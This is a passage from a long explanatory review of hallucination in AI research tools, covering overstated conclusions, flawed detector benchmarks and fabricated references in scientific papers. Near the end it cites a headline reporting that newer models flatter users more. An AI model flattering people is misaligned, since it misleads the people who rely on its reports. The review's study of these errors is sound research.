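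Onweller and colleagues also varied how many searches and other tool calls an agent could make. As the limit rose from 2 to 150, the share of citations that supported the facts fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. They attribute the drop to information overload. Another possible cause is that agents with more sources write more sentences that combine several of them, which the scoring penalises.

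A yes-or-no verdict cannot show how far a claim goes beyond its evidence. Singha Roy and colleagues therefore had one agent search the cited documents for support and another search them for limits and counterevidence. A judge model then scored each of a report's main conclusions from 1, for no overstatement, to 5. On one of their four question sets, the results were:

| System | Materially overstated (3 or more) | Severely overstated (4 or more) |
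|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with search | 27% | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna with search | 29% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with search | 52% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 with search | 60% | 6% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 93% | 35% |

Some of the overstated claims combined findings that no source had tested together. In one report, an agent claimed that three ways of saving computation would together prevent a large rise in response time, although the sources had studied them only separately. The exact percentages are uncertain, because a person who scored 73 of the claims agreed with only 62% of the judge's verdicts of material overstatement.

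One likely cause of overstated claims is that the agents rarely read their sources in full. GPT-5.6 Luna opened 19% of the documents it cited, and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. Singha Roy and colleagues then gave both models the full documents and told them to match their claims to the evidence. The share of materially overstated claims fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. Providing only the documents or only the instructions helped much less.

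More errors arise when agents pass their notes to each other. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traced errors through three open-source systems in which some agents search, others take notes and another assembles the report. Agents that summarised one document at a time made mistakes in 1% to 15% of sampled sentences, while those that wrote research notes from several documents made mistakes in 47% to 71%.

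Many of these mistakes were lost or incomplete citations for statements that the agent's input supported. In the AI-Q system, the agent that assembled the report introduced 85% of the errors in the final text, but only about 31% of its errors were hallucinations. A low citation-support score therefore does not mean that every statement without a supporting citation is false. These percentages are approximate because the method for classifying errors agreed with human labels 76% of the time.

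Romanov and colleagues asked seven research agents to find the 19 original papers behind a table of calcium-binding measurements in a 2006 review and extract the data. They compared the results with a reference set that experts had compiled. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, found 53.7% of the papers on average. GPT-5.5 found 38.9% and Edison, a specialised literature-search agent, found 29.5%. A single table of mostly old papers is a narrow test, but missing half the evidence would be a serious flaw in any systematic review.

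The models did much better when the team supplied the articles and an expert's instructions, with GPT-5.5 extracting 95.7% of the values and experimental conditions correctly. Across all seven models, the binding constants were right at least 99% of the time, but the type of protein preparation was right only 80.7% of the time. Attaching a number to the wrong preparation is another way of citing a real paper for something it does not say, and a checker that compares only numbers would miss the error.

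### Results that no source contains

Suppose a laboratory measures the melting point of a compound that nobody has made before. A search would find no source for that number, just as it would find none for a number a chatbot had invented. Huang and colleagues' scoring labels both inconclusive and contradicted claims "unsupported", so the two numbers would get the same verdict. They acknowledge that their checkers can only compare a claim with existing literature, not test it by experiment.

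The evidence for a new result is the laboratory's own record. A checker can catch a copying error or an invented value by comparing the sentence in the draft with the instrument's output or the analysis script's results. A match shows that the sentence is grounded in the data. If the instrument was badly calibrated, however, both will be wrong, and only further measurements can expose the error.

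Literature checks still help with the claims around a new result, such as the known properties of similar compounds. They can also find earlier work that conflicts with the result, though a conflict does not show which is wrong. In Romanov and colleagues' study, nearly all the models gave answers that conflicted with some entries in the expert-compiled dataset, and the errors turned out to be in the dataset.

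A claim to be the first to report something is even harder to check, because its evidence is the absence of earlier papers. If a search agent finds only half of the relevant literature, its failure to find an earlier report is weak evidence that none exists.

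## How far the reported scores can be trusted

A detector's AUROC measures how well its scores match a set of labels. If many of the labels are wrong, the AUROC is misleading. Even an accurate AUROC may not carry over to a scientist's draft, which comes from a different model and usually contains fewer errors than a test set.

### Labels from word overlap

Many studies avoid labelling answers by hand and instead use a program to compare each one with a reference answer. A common choice is ROUGE-L, a measure from research on summarisation. It finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed. If this sequence has $k$ words, the answer has $n$ and the reference has $m$, the score is

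$$\text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{2k}{n+m}$$

Studies often label an answer a hallucination if it scores below 0.3. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), by Janiak and colleagues, gives examples of answers mislabeled this way. Asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, a model replied, "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813." The reference was "1813", so the score is 2/13, or 0.15, and the right answer counts as a hallucination. Another model answered "23 episodes" where the reference was "24 episodes", which scores 0.5 and counts as correct. With a one-word reference, every right answer of six or more words falls below the threshold.

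Janiak and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B answer about 3,600 to 4,150 questions from each of three sets: Google searches, trivia, and SQuAD (a reading test, used here without its passages). They labelled every answer twice, once with ROUGE-L and once with GPT-4o-mini as a judge, which was given the reference answer. On the Google searches, ROUGE-L marked 7.8% of Mistral's answers correct, and the judge marked 39.0% correct.

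Three volunteers then labelled 200 of Mistral's answers to Google searches and found 70 hallucinations. The published precision, recall and agreement figures correspond to these counts:

| Source of labels | Answers labelled hallucinated | Truly hallucinated | Actually correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 167 | 67 | 100 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 91 | 67 | 24 |

Each method missed only three of the 70 hallucinations, but ROUGE-L mislabelled 100 of the 130 correct answers. The team deliberately included answers on which the two methods disagreed, so both probably do better on a random sample. The methods can't have disagreed on all 200 answers, although the paper's appendix implies that they did. If they had, exactly one method would have caught each hallucination and their counts would add up to 70, but each caught 67.

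### How the AUROCs changed

Janiak and colleagues scored the same detectors against both sets of labels. These are the average AUROCs over the three question sets, for prompts without worked examples:

| Detector | Llama, ROUGE-L | Llama, judge | Mistral, ROUGE-L | Mistral, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
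| Length-normalised entropy | 0.547 | 0.617 | 0.679 | 0.633 |
| EigenScore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| eRank | 0.765 | 0.638 | 0.765 | 0.611 |
| Length of the answer | 0.790 | 0.643 | 0.908 | 0.644 |

EigenScore measures how much hidden states vary between repeated answers, and eRank measures how widely the hidden states of one answer spread. Both looked better than perplexity under ROUGE-L but lost much of their advantage over guessing under the judge's labels.

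Among the established detectors, the largest fall was for perplexity with Mistral on Google searches, from 0.852 to 0.584. The paper reports this as a 45.9% drop because it divides the difference by the lower score, but the drop is 31% of the original score. Perplexity's lead over guessing, which scores 0.5, is more informative than either percentage. It shrank by about three quarters, from 0.352 to 0.084.

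Semantic entropy had the highest AUROC under the judge's labels for both models and was among the most stable methods. It was less stable when measured by the area under the precision-recall curve, where its average for Mistral fell from 0.909 to 0.685. Part of that fall comes from a change in the share of answers labeled wrong, which affects this measure. On trivia, for example, the judge's labels cut that share for Mistral from 71% to 35%.

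### Answer length as a baseline

Under ROUGE-L, the number of tokens in the answer is the best detector in the table for both models, because the formula penalises right answers for being long. The team also repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers, which added no information, and one AUROC on Google searches rose from 0.852 to 0.964 after four repetitions.

Length remained informative under the judge's labels, because wrong answers tended to be longer and more variable in length. With five worked examples in the prompt, the best length measure for Llama was variation in length across ten answers, with an average AUROC of 0.751 against 0.773 for semantic entropy. For Mistral it was average length, with 0.713 against 0.732. Janiak and colleagues write that such measures rival or exceed detectors like semantic entropy. "Rival" is fair, but on average the best length measures scored about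 0.02 lower than semantic entropy. The best measure also differed between the models, and variation in length reached only 0.610 for Mistral.

Answer length may score well partly because the study counted refusals as hallucinations, although a refusal presents nothing false as fact. With worked examples in the prompt, Llama refused 19% of the Google searches and 22% of the SQuAD questions. A refusal is usually a full sentence, while an answer may be one or two words, so length can easily separate them. But Mistral refused far less often, and the length of a single answer still had an AUROC of 0.693. A new detector should therefore have to score higher than answer length before anyone credits it with finding hallucinations.

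### Errors in the better labels

The judge's labels are much better than ROUGE-L's, but the judge still labelled 24 of the 130 correct answers in the human check as hallucinated. On the 200 answers in that check, a detector that agreed perfectly with the volunteers would have an AUROC of only 0.85 against the judge's labels and 0.66 against ROUGE-L's. Both figures would probably be higher on a random sample, which would contain fewer disputed answers.

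Random labelling errors tend to lower every detector's score, but systematic errors can raise some scores and lower others. For example, if a judge wrongly rejects long answers, a detector that flags long answers will score higher than it should. A probe can learn these errors directly if the same judge labels its training data. This is also a concern with the Claude labels that Obeso and colleagues used.

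### Two benchmarks from 2026

Papers on individual detectors use different models, questions and labels, which makes their scores hard to compare. Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHalDet*, ran 16 detectors on 17 datasets under one protocol. The models were four open ones with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and GPT-4o-mini labelled the answers. Averaged over the four models, the AUROCs for seven of the methods were:

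| Detector | Questions | RAGTruth | Summaries | Mathematics | Code | Tool calls | All datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA, a probe | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| MIND, a probe | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Model judges its own answer | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Perplexity | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
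| SelfCheckGPT with an entailment model | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Stated confidence | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The two probes lead overall, but their AUROCs range from about 0.9 on tool calls to below 0.65 on summaries. On code, both score slightly below the model's judgement of its own answer. The ranking of methods also changes with the model. In a smaller test with Llama-3.3-70B, perplexity reached 0.81 on multiple-choice science questions and SAPLMA only 0.68. SAPLMA's 0.75 on RAGTruth is another reason to doubt the near-chance result that Hussain and Kantarcioglu reported on that dataset.

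The comparison favours the probes because Li and colleagues trained them on 60% of each dataset and tested them on another 20%, with labels from the same judge throughout. The tests therefore excluded the distribution shift that removes much of the probes' advantage on new data.

Semantic entropy's low rank conflicts with Janiak and colleagues' results. Both teams tested Llama-3.1-8B on trivia with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and they got opposite rankings:

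| Detector | Janiak and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| Perplexity | 0.79 | 0.91 |

Several differences in method could contribute to the discrepancy. Li and colleagues used five samples instead of ten, different prompts and another entailment model, and excluded refusals. They also weighted each sampled answer by the probability of its whole sequence. If they did not adjust for length, one answer can dominate. For example, if two long answers with log-probabilities of −20 and −30 disagree, the first gets about 22,000 times the weight of the second, and the entropy is almost zero. This would help explain why semantic entropy scored only 0.51 to 0.52 on mathematics with the two Llama models. Farquhar and colleagues normalised for length or simply counted answers, so the benchmark is weak evidence against their version.

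Li and colleagues also inflated the lowest AUROCs by reversing the scores of any detector that ranked the test answers backwards, much as Orgad and colleagues did. On one coding test with only 33 answers, this rule would give random scores an average AUROC of about 0.59 instead of 0.5.

*HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) compared six methods on 600 answers from four models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. The best method, with an AUROC of 0.688, had the model rate its confidence in each of its claims from 1 to 10. Agreement among five answers scored 0.638 and semantic entropy 0.527. Stated confidence came first here but near the bottom in *OpenHalDet*. When Cherif averaged the scores across combinations of model and question set instead of pooling the answers, agreement scored higher than stated confidence, at 0.686 to 0.627.

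Three of the six methods, including semantic entropy, tended to give correct answers higher hallucination scores than wrong ones. Cherif reversed these three methods' scores after seeing this, but a user without labels for which answers are correct would not know to do so.

Pooling the answers can also distort the scores, because error rates varied widely between question sets. The models were wrong on 93% of the TruthfulQA answers, 74% of the Google searches and 2.5% of the school science questions. A program that recognised only which set a question came from, and ranked the sets by difficulty, would have a pooled AUROC of about 0.91. That is far above the best detector's score, even though the program could not separate right answers from wrong ones within any set. Agreement among answers reached an AUROC of 0.93 on the school science questions, but that result depends on only five wrong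 answers.

Together, the two benchmarks give little support for a fixed ranking of methods.

### From a good AUROC to a useful flag

AUROC does not depend on the base rate, but precision does. Suppose a draft contains 200 factual claims and 8 are wrong, a base rate of 4%. A detector with 80% recall also flags 10% of correct claims. It flags 6.4 wrong claims on average (0.8 × 8) and 19.2 correct ones (0.1 × 192), so only a quarter of its flags are right. In general, with recall $r$, false-positive rate $f$ and base rate $b$,

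$$\text{precision} = \frac{rb}{rb + f(1-b)}$$

Such a detector can still save work. The author checks about 26 flagged claims and finds about six of the eight errors, whereas checking 26 claims at random would find about one. But one or two errors remain among the unflagged claims.

Few detectors reach 80% recall with 10% false positives. If the scores of right and wrong claims follow normal distributions of equal width, that performance corresponds to an AUROC of 0.93, while the best overall average in *OpenHalDet* was 0.75. Under the same assumption, a detector with an AUROC of 0.75 would catch only about three of the eight errors while raising the same 19 false alarms, so its precision would be 13%.

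### Error rates of current models

The right base rate depends on the model, the task and the definition of an error. In August 2025, OpenAI reported that on real ChatGPT traffic with web browsing, 4.5% of the claims from GPT-5's reasoning version were wrong, compared with 9.6% from the non-reasoning version. OpenAI reported a rate of about 1% or lower for the reasoning version on three public sets of prompts for long factual answers, also with browsing.

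AIgazine's summary of OpenAI's later system card for GPT-5.2 gives 0.8% for that model's reasoning version and 1.1% for GPT-5's, on prompts that resemble ChatGPT conversations. The GPT-5 figure is about a quarter of the earlier one. A change of prompts or grading can evidently affect the score more than a new model does.

OpenAI's figures for newer models are harder to use. AI Tools Verified's *OpenAI updates GPT‑5.5 Instant with fewer hallucinations and new controls* (2026) quotes a 52.5% reduction in hallucinated claims compared with GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts, but a relative reduction does not show how often either model hallucinates. GPT-6 Astra's system card includes an internal hallucination benchmark, but two Stanford researchers told Fortune (2026) that the card does not always properly explain how OpenAI ran its evaluations. The launch post reports the highest score at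 any effort setting, so ordinary use may give worse results.

Research tasks can produce much higher error rates, such as the 27% of GPT-5.6 Sol's main conclusions that Singha Roy and colleagues judged materially overstated. So can difficult questions answered from memory, as with the older GPT-5-mini's 57% on SimpleQA. The same detector, with 80% recall and 10% false positives, would do as follows on 200 claims at each rate:

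| Source of the base rate | Base rate | Wrong claims | Wrong claims flagged | Correct claims flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 reasoning, chat-like prompts | 0.8% | 1.6 | 1.3 | 19.8 | 6% |
| GPT-5 reasoning, real traffic, browsing | 4.5% | 9.0 | 7.2 | 19.1 | 27% |
| GPT-5 non-reasoning, real traffic, browsing | 9.6% | 19.2 | 15.4 | 18.1 | 46% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, overstated conclusions, search | 27% | 54 | 43 | 15 | 75% |
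| GPT-5-mini, SimpleQA, no search | 57% | 114 | 91 | 9 | 91% |

If 0.8% of claims were wrong, an author would have to check about 21 flagged claims to find one error. For half the flags to be right at the same recall, the detector could flag no more than about 0.6% of correct claims. Checking would still be necessary at this base rate, because a 200-claim draft would have about an 80% chance of containing at least one error if errors were independent.

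The high precision for overstated conclusions depends on having a detector that can find them. Researchers have tested perplexity, semantic entropy and most probes mainly on factual errors. A conclusion that overstates its source may be fluent, probable and consistent across samples, so these methods may miss it.

### The gap between tests and use

An appendix to *OpenHalDet* lists the models and datasets used to produce the original results for its detectors. Thirteen of the 17 entries list only open models, mostly with a few billion to 70 billion parameters, and the newest are from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. Nine entries include TriviaQA, a dataset of short trivia questions. Such questions are convenient because they have answer keys, but they are a poor substitute for a paragraph that combines results from several papers.

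These models also make far more errors than the ones scientists now use. In Janiak and colleagues' tests, the models answered wrongly or refused to answer 29% to 82% of questions. At those rates, the detector in the worked example would have a precision of 77% to 97%, compared with 25% on the draft.

Newer models may also make different kinds of errors. As models learn more facts or abstain more often, they should make fewer arbitrary guesses. A larger share of the remaining errors may then be ones that the model repeats every time or takes from a misread source, which semantic entropy tends to miss. Rathmayr and colleagues' probe did worse on GPT-4's responses than on average, which is consistent with this shift, but how far the shift has happened in current frontier models is uncertain.

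Limited access makes the reported scores even harder to apply to Claude and the newest GPT models, because most of the leading methods in *OpenHalDet* cannot run directly on them. An open model can read the text they generate instead, but its scores on text from an older open model may not hold for text from these models.

### What a convincing test would contain

A convincing test would use drafts that scientists had produced with current frontier models, both with and without search. It would cover the kinds of claims that appear in papers, including numbers, experimental conditions, citations, and statements about what a result means. At least two experts would independently label each claim against the full sources, and the study would report how often they disagreed. It would also distinguish false claims from true claims that the cited source does not support.

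In a trustworthy test, before seeing the test labels, researchers would fix the detector, the threshold, and whether a high score means a hallucination is more or less likely. They would keep hallucinations as common in the test data as they are in actual use, and report precision and recall at that threshold, along with results for each model and type of claim. They would also compare the detector with predictions based on answer length or the subject's popularity, and with a second model that can search the web. If the detector could not beat these, its extra complexity would have little practical value.

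Such a test would have to be large. With 100 wrong claims, a measured recall of 80% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. Finding that many would mean checking about 2,500 claims if 4% are wrong, or 12,500 if 0.8% are. Researchers could save effort by checking every flagged claim and a random sample of the rest. That would measure precision well, but recall would remain uncertain unless the sample was large, because errors among unflagged claims would be rare.

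## Fabricated references in scientific papers

Researchers can count fabricated references across millions of papers by searching for each cited work in databases, which list most cited works that exist. Counting other kinds of hallucination at that scale would be far harder. Counts of fabricated references leave out real papers that do not support the claims they are cited for.

### How a lookup works

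*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. The software split each reference into fields such as author and title, then searched for the title in a local index built from two scholarly databases, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. The search allowed for small differences between titles, such as spelling mistakes. This first search matched 95.1% of the references.

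Most of the other 4.9% were not fabrications. Some pointed to non-academic sources, which scholarly databases don't cover, and in others the software had extracted the title badly. GPT-4o-mini removed the non-academic items, which cut the unmatched share to 2.33%. A second search with cleaner titles cut it to 1.54%. The software then searched Google Scholar for the remaining titles and accepted a reference if it found a clear match or several papers that cited a work with that title.

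All these steps are necessary because fabricated references are rare. They make up well under 1% of references in most archives, so a checker that stopped after the first search would raise mostly false alarms. At the same match rate, an author with 50 references should expect two or three to go unmatched for harmless reasons.

A fabricated reference that several papers have copied would pass the Google Scholar step. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of Google Scholar entries that match no real publication and exist only because papers cite them. An author checking a reference should therefore open the article itself or its page on the publisher's site.

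Matching only titles also misses references that combine a real title with invented details. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, used a score that includes authors and year:

$$\text{score} = 60\,T + 20\,A + 20\,Y$$

Here $T$ is the number of words that the two titles share, divided by the number of distinct words in the two titles combined. $A$ measures how much the author lists overlap, and $Y$ measures how closely the years agree, each from 0 to 1. Naser counted a score of 80 or more as a confirmed match and 65 to 79 as a probable one.

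An example from Niimi (2025), *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, shows how the score works. When asked for papers on a marketing technique, GPT-4.1 cited a nonexistent one, "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making" (2010). It had apparently combined author names, the start of a title and a journal from different real works. The closest real title is "RFM and CLV: Using Iso-Value Curves for Customer Base Analysis" (2005). The titles share 6 of 14 distinct words, and the authors and years differ, so the score is about 26.

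A real paper can also score too low to count as a confirmed match. For example, the score is 70 if a model gives the right authors and year but leaves out a subtitle that contains half of the title's words.

### An estimate across four archives

Some real works are missing from every database, so an unmatched reference is not proof of fabrication. The share of unmatched references was fairly stable until ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so Zhao and colleagues counted only the increase above that baseline. For example, if 1.0% of references went unmatched before and 1.3% do now, the estimated fabrication rate is 0.3%. This method estimates how many references are fabricated but doesn't identify which ones.

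These are the estimates for August 2025:

| Archive | Content | References checked | Fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Preprints in physics, mathematics and computing | 44.1 million | 0.39% |
| bioRxiv | Preprints in biology | 21.2 million | 0.21% |
| SSRN | Preprints in social science, law and the humanities | 26.8 million | 1.91% |
| PubMed Central (10% sample) | Journal articles in biomedicine | 19.2 million | 0.27% |

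The steepest rise began in mid-2024. Zhao and colleagues extended the trend to the end of 2025 and estimated 146,932 fabricated references in the four archives for that year.

That total may be much too low, because two of the monthly counts behind it do not fit the fabrication rates. The team gives 767 fabricated references for SSRN in August and 8,140 for PubMed Central. SSRN averages roughly 390,000 references a month in this dataset, so a rate of 1.91% would give about 7,500 fabrications. The PubMed Central sample averages about 280,000, so a rate of 0.27% would give about 760. The two counts look swapped. If they are, the total includes only the sampled tenth of PubMed Central and leaves out some 80,000 fabrications a year. Otherwise, SSRN's count is too small by a similar amount.

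Most of the growth came from papers with a small share of unmatched references. On arXiv, the proportion of papers with up to 10% unmatched references rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the proportion with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. This suggests that many authors accept a few bad suggestions among good ones. Fabrication was also more common in fields and manuscripts whose wording suggested heavy use of language models, but the correlation across arXiv's subfields was 0.44, so other causes may also contribute.

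Less experienced authors were more likely to cite works that do not exist. Last authors on affected arXiv papers had published 62% fewer papers before 2023 than last authors on comparable papers. In PubMed Central, the difference was 27%. When a fabricated reference named real researchers, they tended to be prominent, with 69% more publications than researchers named in comparable real references. This fits the evidence from Claude 3.5 Haiku that a familiar name can stop a model from declining to answer.

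Existing checks stop few of these references. arXiv's moderators screen submissions but do not systematically check reference lists. Zhao and colleagues estimated from 30,981 rejected manuscripts that 78.8% of fabricated references get past moderation. They also found the published versions, in PubMed Central, of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references. These versions still contained 85.3% of the fabricated references. The true figure may be somewhat lower if some unmatched references were real but obscure works, since authors had no reason to remove those.

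### Confirmed cases in biomedicine

Maxim Topaz, a health-AI researcher at Columbia University, became interested in the problem after nearly publishing a fabricated reference himself. He told 林 (2026), in an interview for *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, that he had used a chatbot to polish a commentary. He knew that chatbots invent references, so he checked all of those in the commentary, but he did not notice that the chatbot had added a fabricated one. The journal's editor caught it.

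Topaz and colleagues published their audit in *The Lancet* in May 2026. They checked individual references in PubMed Central's open-access articles from January 2023 to February 2026, rather than estimating an excess. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes the method. Software retrieved the record behind each reference's identifier and compared it with the details in the citing paper. After filters removed harmless mismatches, the software searched for the remaining references in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. The team counted a reference as fabricated only if none of the four listed it. If the work existed but the identifier belonged to another article, they recorded a reference error.

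Among 97.1 million references, they found 4,046 fabrications in 2,810 papers. The rise was steep:

| Period | Papers with a fabricated reference |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 |
| First seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 |

The rate of fabricated references was 57% higher in review articles than in other papers, which matters because clinical guidelines often rely on reviews. Of the affected papers, 91% had only one or two fabricated references. In the most extreme case, a paper on urinary surgery, 18 of the 30 references that the team checked did not exist. These fabricated references named real urologists and fit the paper's narrow topic.

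The system's precision was 91%, so around 360 of the 4,046 may be real references. Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews, objected in Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) that the letter gives too little detail about the method. The team had validated the method on 500 records. Topaz and colleagues could not determine the cause of the rise. The timing is consistent with chatbots being the cause, since a paper takes 100 to 200 days from submission to publication, but paper mills, which sell manuscripts to researchers, may account for some cases.

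### Why the two counts differ

Both teams studied PubMed Central, but Zhao and colleagues estimated a rate about 20 times as high as Topaz and colleagues found. Topaz and colleagues found 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in the last quarter of 2025. They checked about 39 references per paper, so roughly 0.013% of references were fabricated. Zhao and colleagues estimated 0.27% for August 2025.

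The main reason is probably that Topaz and colleagues checked only references with a PubMed identifier, a number that PubMed assigns to each article it lists. This excluded 28.5 million of the 125.6 million references, or 23%, according to Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026). A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's article suggested that publishers and PubMed Central add most identifiers by matching references to the database. If so, a reference to a nonexistent work would usually get no identifier, and the audit would not check it.

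This explanation is numerically plausible. If 0.27% of all references were fabricated and almost all of the fabrications lacked an identifier, about 1.2% of the references without identifiers would be fabricated. The same reader found more than 300 suspicious articles just by searching for reference lists that contained both "Doe J" and "Smith J", two common placeholder names. The audit also counted a reference as fabricated only if it passed several filters, and the team estimated the audit's precision but not its recall.

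Zhao and colleagues' method could instead overcount, because their estimate includes anything that raised the unmatched share after 2022, such as more citations of works too new for the databases. The stable baseline before 2023 makes a large error of this kind less likely. The method also misses some bad references, since a real title with invented authors counts as a match. Their estimate of the size of the problem is probably closer to the truth than Topaz and colleagues', but correcting a particular paper requires checking each reference, as Topaz and colleagues did.

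### How often models fabricate references

Published papers contain only the fabrications that authors failed to remove. To see what models produce in the first place, Naser asked ten models without web search for papers on 101 topics in engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI. The models gave 69,557 references. The table shows the share that counted as fabricated when a match needed a score of 80, as in Naser's main results, and when 65 was enough:

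| Model | Below 80 | Below 65 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 11.4% | 9.3% |
| GPT-5-nano | 23.3% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 28.9% | 14.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 33.5% | 11.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.3% | 16.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 47.2% | 23.8% |
| Mistral Small 3 | 48.3% | 18.1% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 48.8% | 19.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 49.4% | 18.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.8% | 22.8% |

The second column of figures is the better measure of fabrication. When Naser had GPT-4.1-mini search the web for 75 references with scores from 65 to 79, it found 71 of them. Most of the references that the stricter rule counts as fabricated are therefore real works with mistakes in the title, authors or year. Niimi checked 100 computer-science references from GPT-4.1 by hand and found a similar pattern: 15 were entirely right, 68 pointed to real papers but had errors, and 17 did not exist.

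Naser also found that, by the stricter rule, 74.1% of references were fabricated when the prompt asked for recent advances, compared with 55.0% when it asked for the most influential papers. These figures cannot cover all the references, because the overall rate was lower than both, at 41.7%.

The missing references probably come from a third type of prompt, which gave the models a list of papers and told them to choose five. The numbers of topics and responses imply 6,060 responses to list prompts and 6,060 to prompts that relied on the models' memory. Each memory prompt asked for at least eight papers, so up to about 38% of the references would have come from lists. If nearly all of those were real, a fabrication rate of about 65% for references from memory would give an overall rate of about 40%, close to the published figure.

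The rates in the table therefore seem to combine references recalled from memory with references copied from a list. This matters most for GPT-5-mini, which gave only 3,555 references. If it chose five papers from each of its 606 lists, it copied 3,030 references and recalled only about 500 from memory. Its low rate may mostly reflect how few references it recalled from memory.

The effect of the wording is more reliable, since all ten models did worse when asked for recent work. Models also did worse in structural engineering than in AI, with rates of 50.1% and 26.6% by the stricter rule. Both results suggest that models recall a paper better when their training text mentions it often. Niimi likewise found that, among the real papers GPT-4.1 named, those with more citations had more accurate details, and that GPT-4.1 reproduced papers with more than about 1,200 citations almost word for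 word.

Naser goes too far in concluding that citation hallucination is purely a response to requests for citations. Naser's evidence is that the models gave no references in 3,030 control responses, but the control prompt told them not to cite any papers. Those responses therefore don't show what the models would do if the prompt didn't mention references.

None of these were frontier models, and newer ones may do much better. Губайловский, in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, reports a Stanford study in which the newest models almost never invented references. Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) carried a similar headline in November. Fabricated references will probably still appear in journals for a while, because papers take time to be published and some authors use older or cheaper models.

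### Detection without a database

Fabricated references tend to vary between attempts, so agreement between models or repeated attempts can help identify real ones. Of the titles that only one model in Naser's study cited, 16.5% matched a real paper. The share was 87.4% for titles that two models cited and 95.6% for those that three or more cited. Repeating the prompt with one model also helped. Of the references that appeared in only one of three attempts, 28.6% were real, compared with 88.9% of those that appeared at least twice.

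The supplied lists may inflate these figures. Every model presumably saw the same lists of real papers, so several models could cite the same paper by copying from the lists rather than recalling it. Naser does not say whether the analysis excluded references taken from the lists. The filter also discards real papers that only one model cites, which may be the specialised ones a researcher most needs to find.

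Another approach is to question the model about its own reference. In *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* (2023), Agrawal, Suzgun, Mackey and Kalai asked models directly whether a work exists. They also asked indirectly, giving only the title and asking who wrote it, several times in separate conversations. The models often gave inconsistent authors for fabricated titles and often named the right authors for real ones.

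The indirect question works like semantic entropy applied to a single detail, and it needs only black-box access. It is likely to wrongly flag obscure papers, whose authors the model may never have learned. Niimi found that GPT-4.1 recalled titles and first authors more easily than other details, so asking for just the first author may work better than asking for the full list.

Naser also trained a classifier that uses only the text of a reference, with 27 features such as the number of authors, the length of the journal's name and the year. Its AUROC was 0.876 when its training data included other references from the same models. When Naser trained it on references from nine models and tested it on those from the tenth, the AUROC averaged 0.834, ranging from 0.672 for Kimi K2.5 to 0.916 for GPT-4o-mini.

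The strongest clues were in the author lists. Fabricated references named fewer authors, and only 5% contained "et al.", compared with 22% of real ones. But the classifier may have been partly detecting which prompt produced a reference. The memory prompts asked for all the authors, so an "et al." may often have come from a supplied list, where the papers were real. Also, many of the classifier's "fabricated" training examples were erroneous references to real papers.

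Naser suggests using the classifier to reduce the number of database searches by 40% to 60%. That could help a publisher screening millions of references. An author with 50 references has little reason to use it, because looking them all up takes little work and is much more reliable.

### Retractions

In July 2026, the journal *PNAS* retracted a commentary on immune tissue in the ageing brain. *谁的锅？* (李 and 梅, 2026) reports that most of the dozen or so references in the commentary could not be found in public databases. The commentary's authors said they had asked Microsoft Copilot to turn a set of PubMed identifiers into formatted references and had not checked the result. They had also used AI to generate a figure, which broke the journal's rules.

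The case shows that a language model can fabricate references even when nobody asks it to find literature. The authors say they already had identifiers for the papers they wanted to cite. A reference manager would have retrieved the correct details from a database, whereas a language model that doesn't look them up can only predict them.

Fake references have also appeared in journal editors' own writing. In November 2026, the publisher Taylor & Francis retracted an editorial on academic freedom from the *Journal of Further and Higher Education*. The journal's editors could not explain how several fake references had got into it, according to Retraction Watch's *Publisher retracts editorial by education journal’s editors for fake references* (2026).

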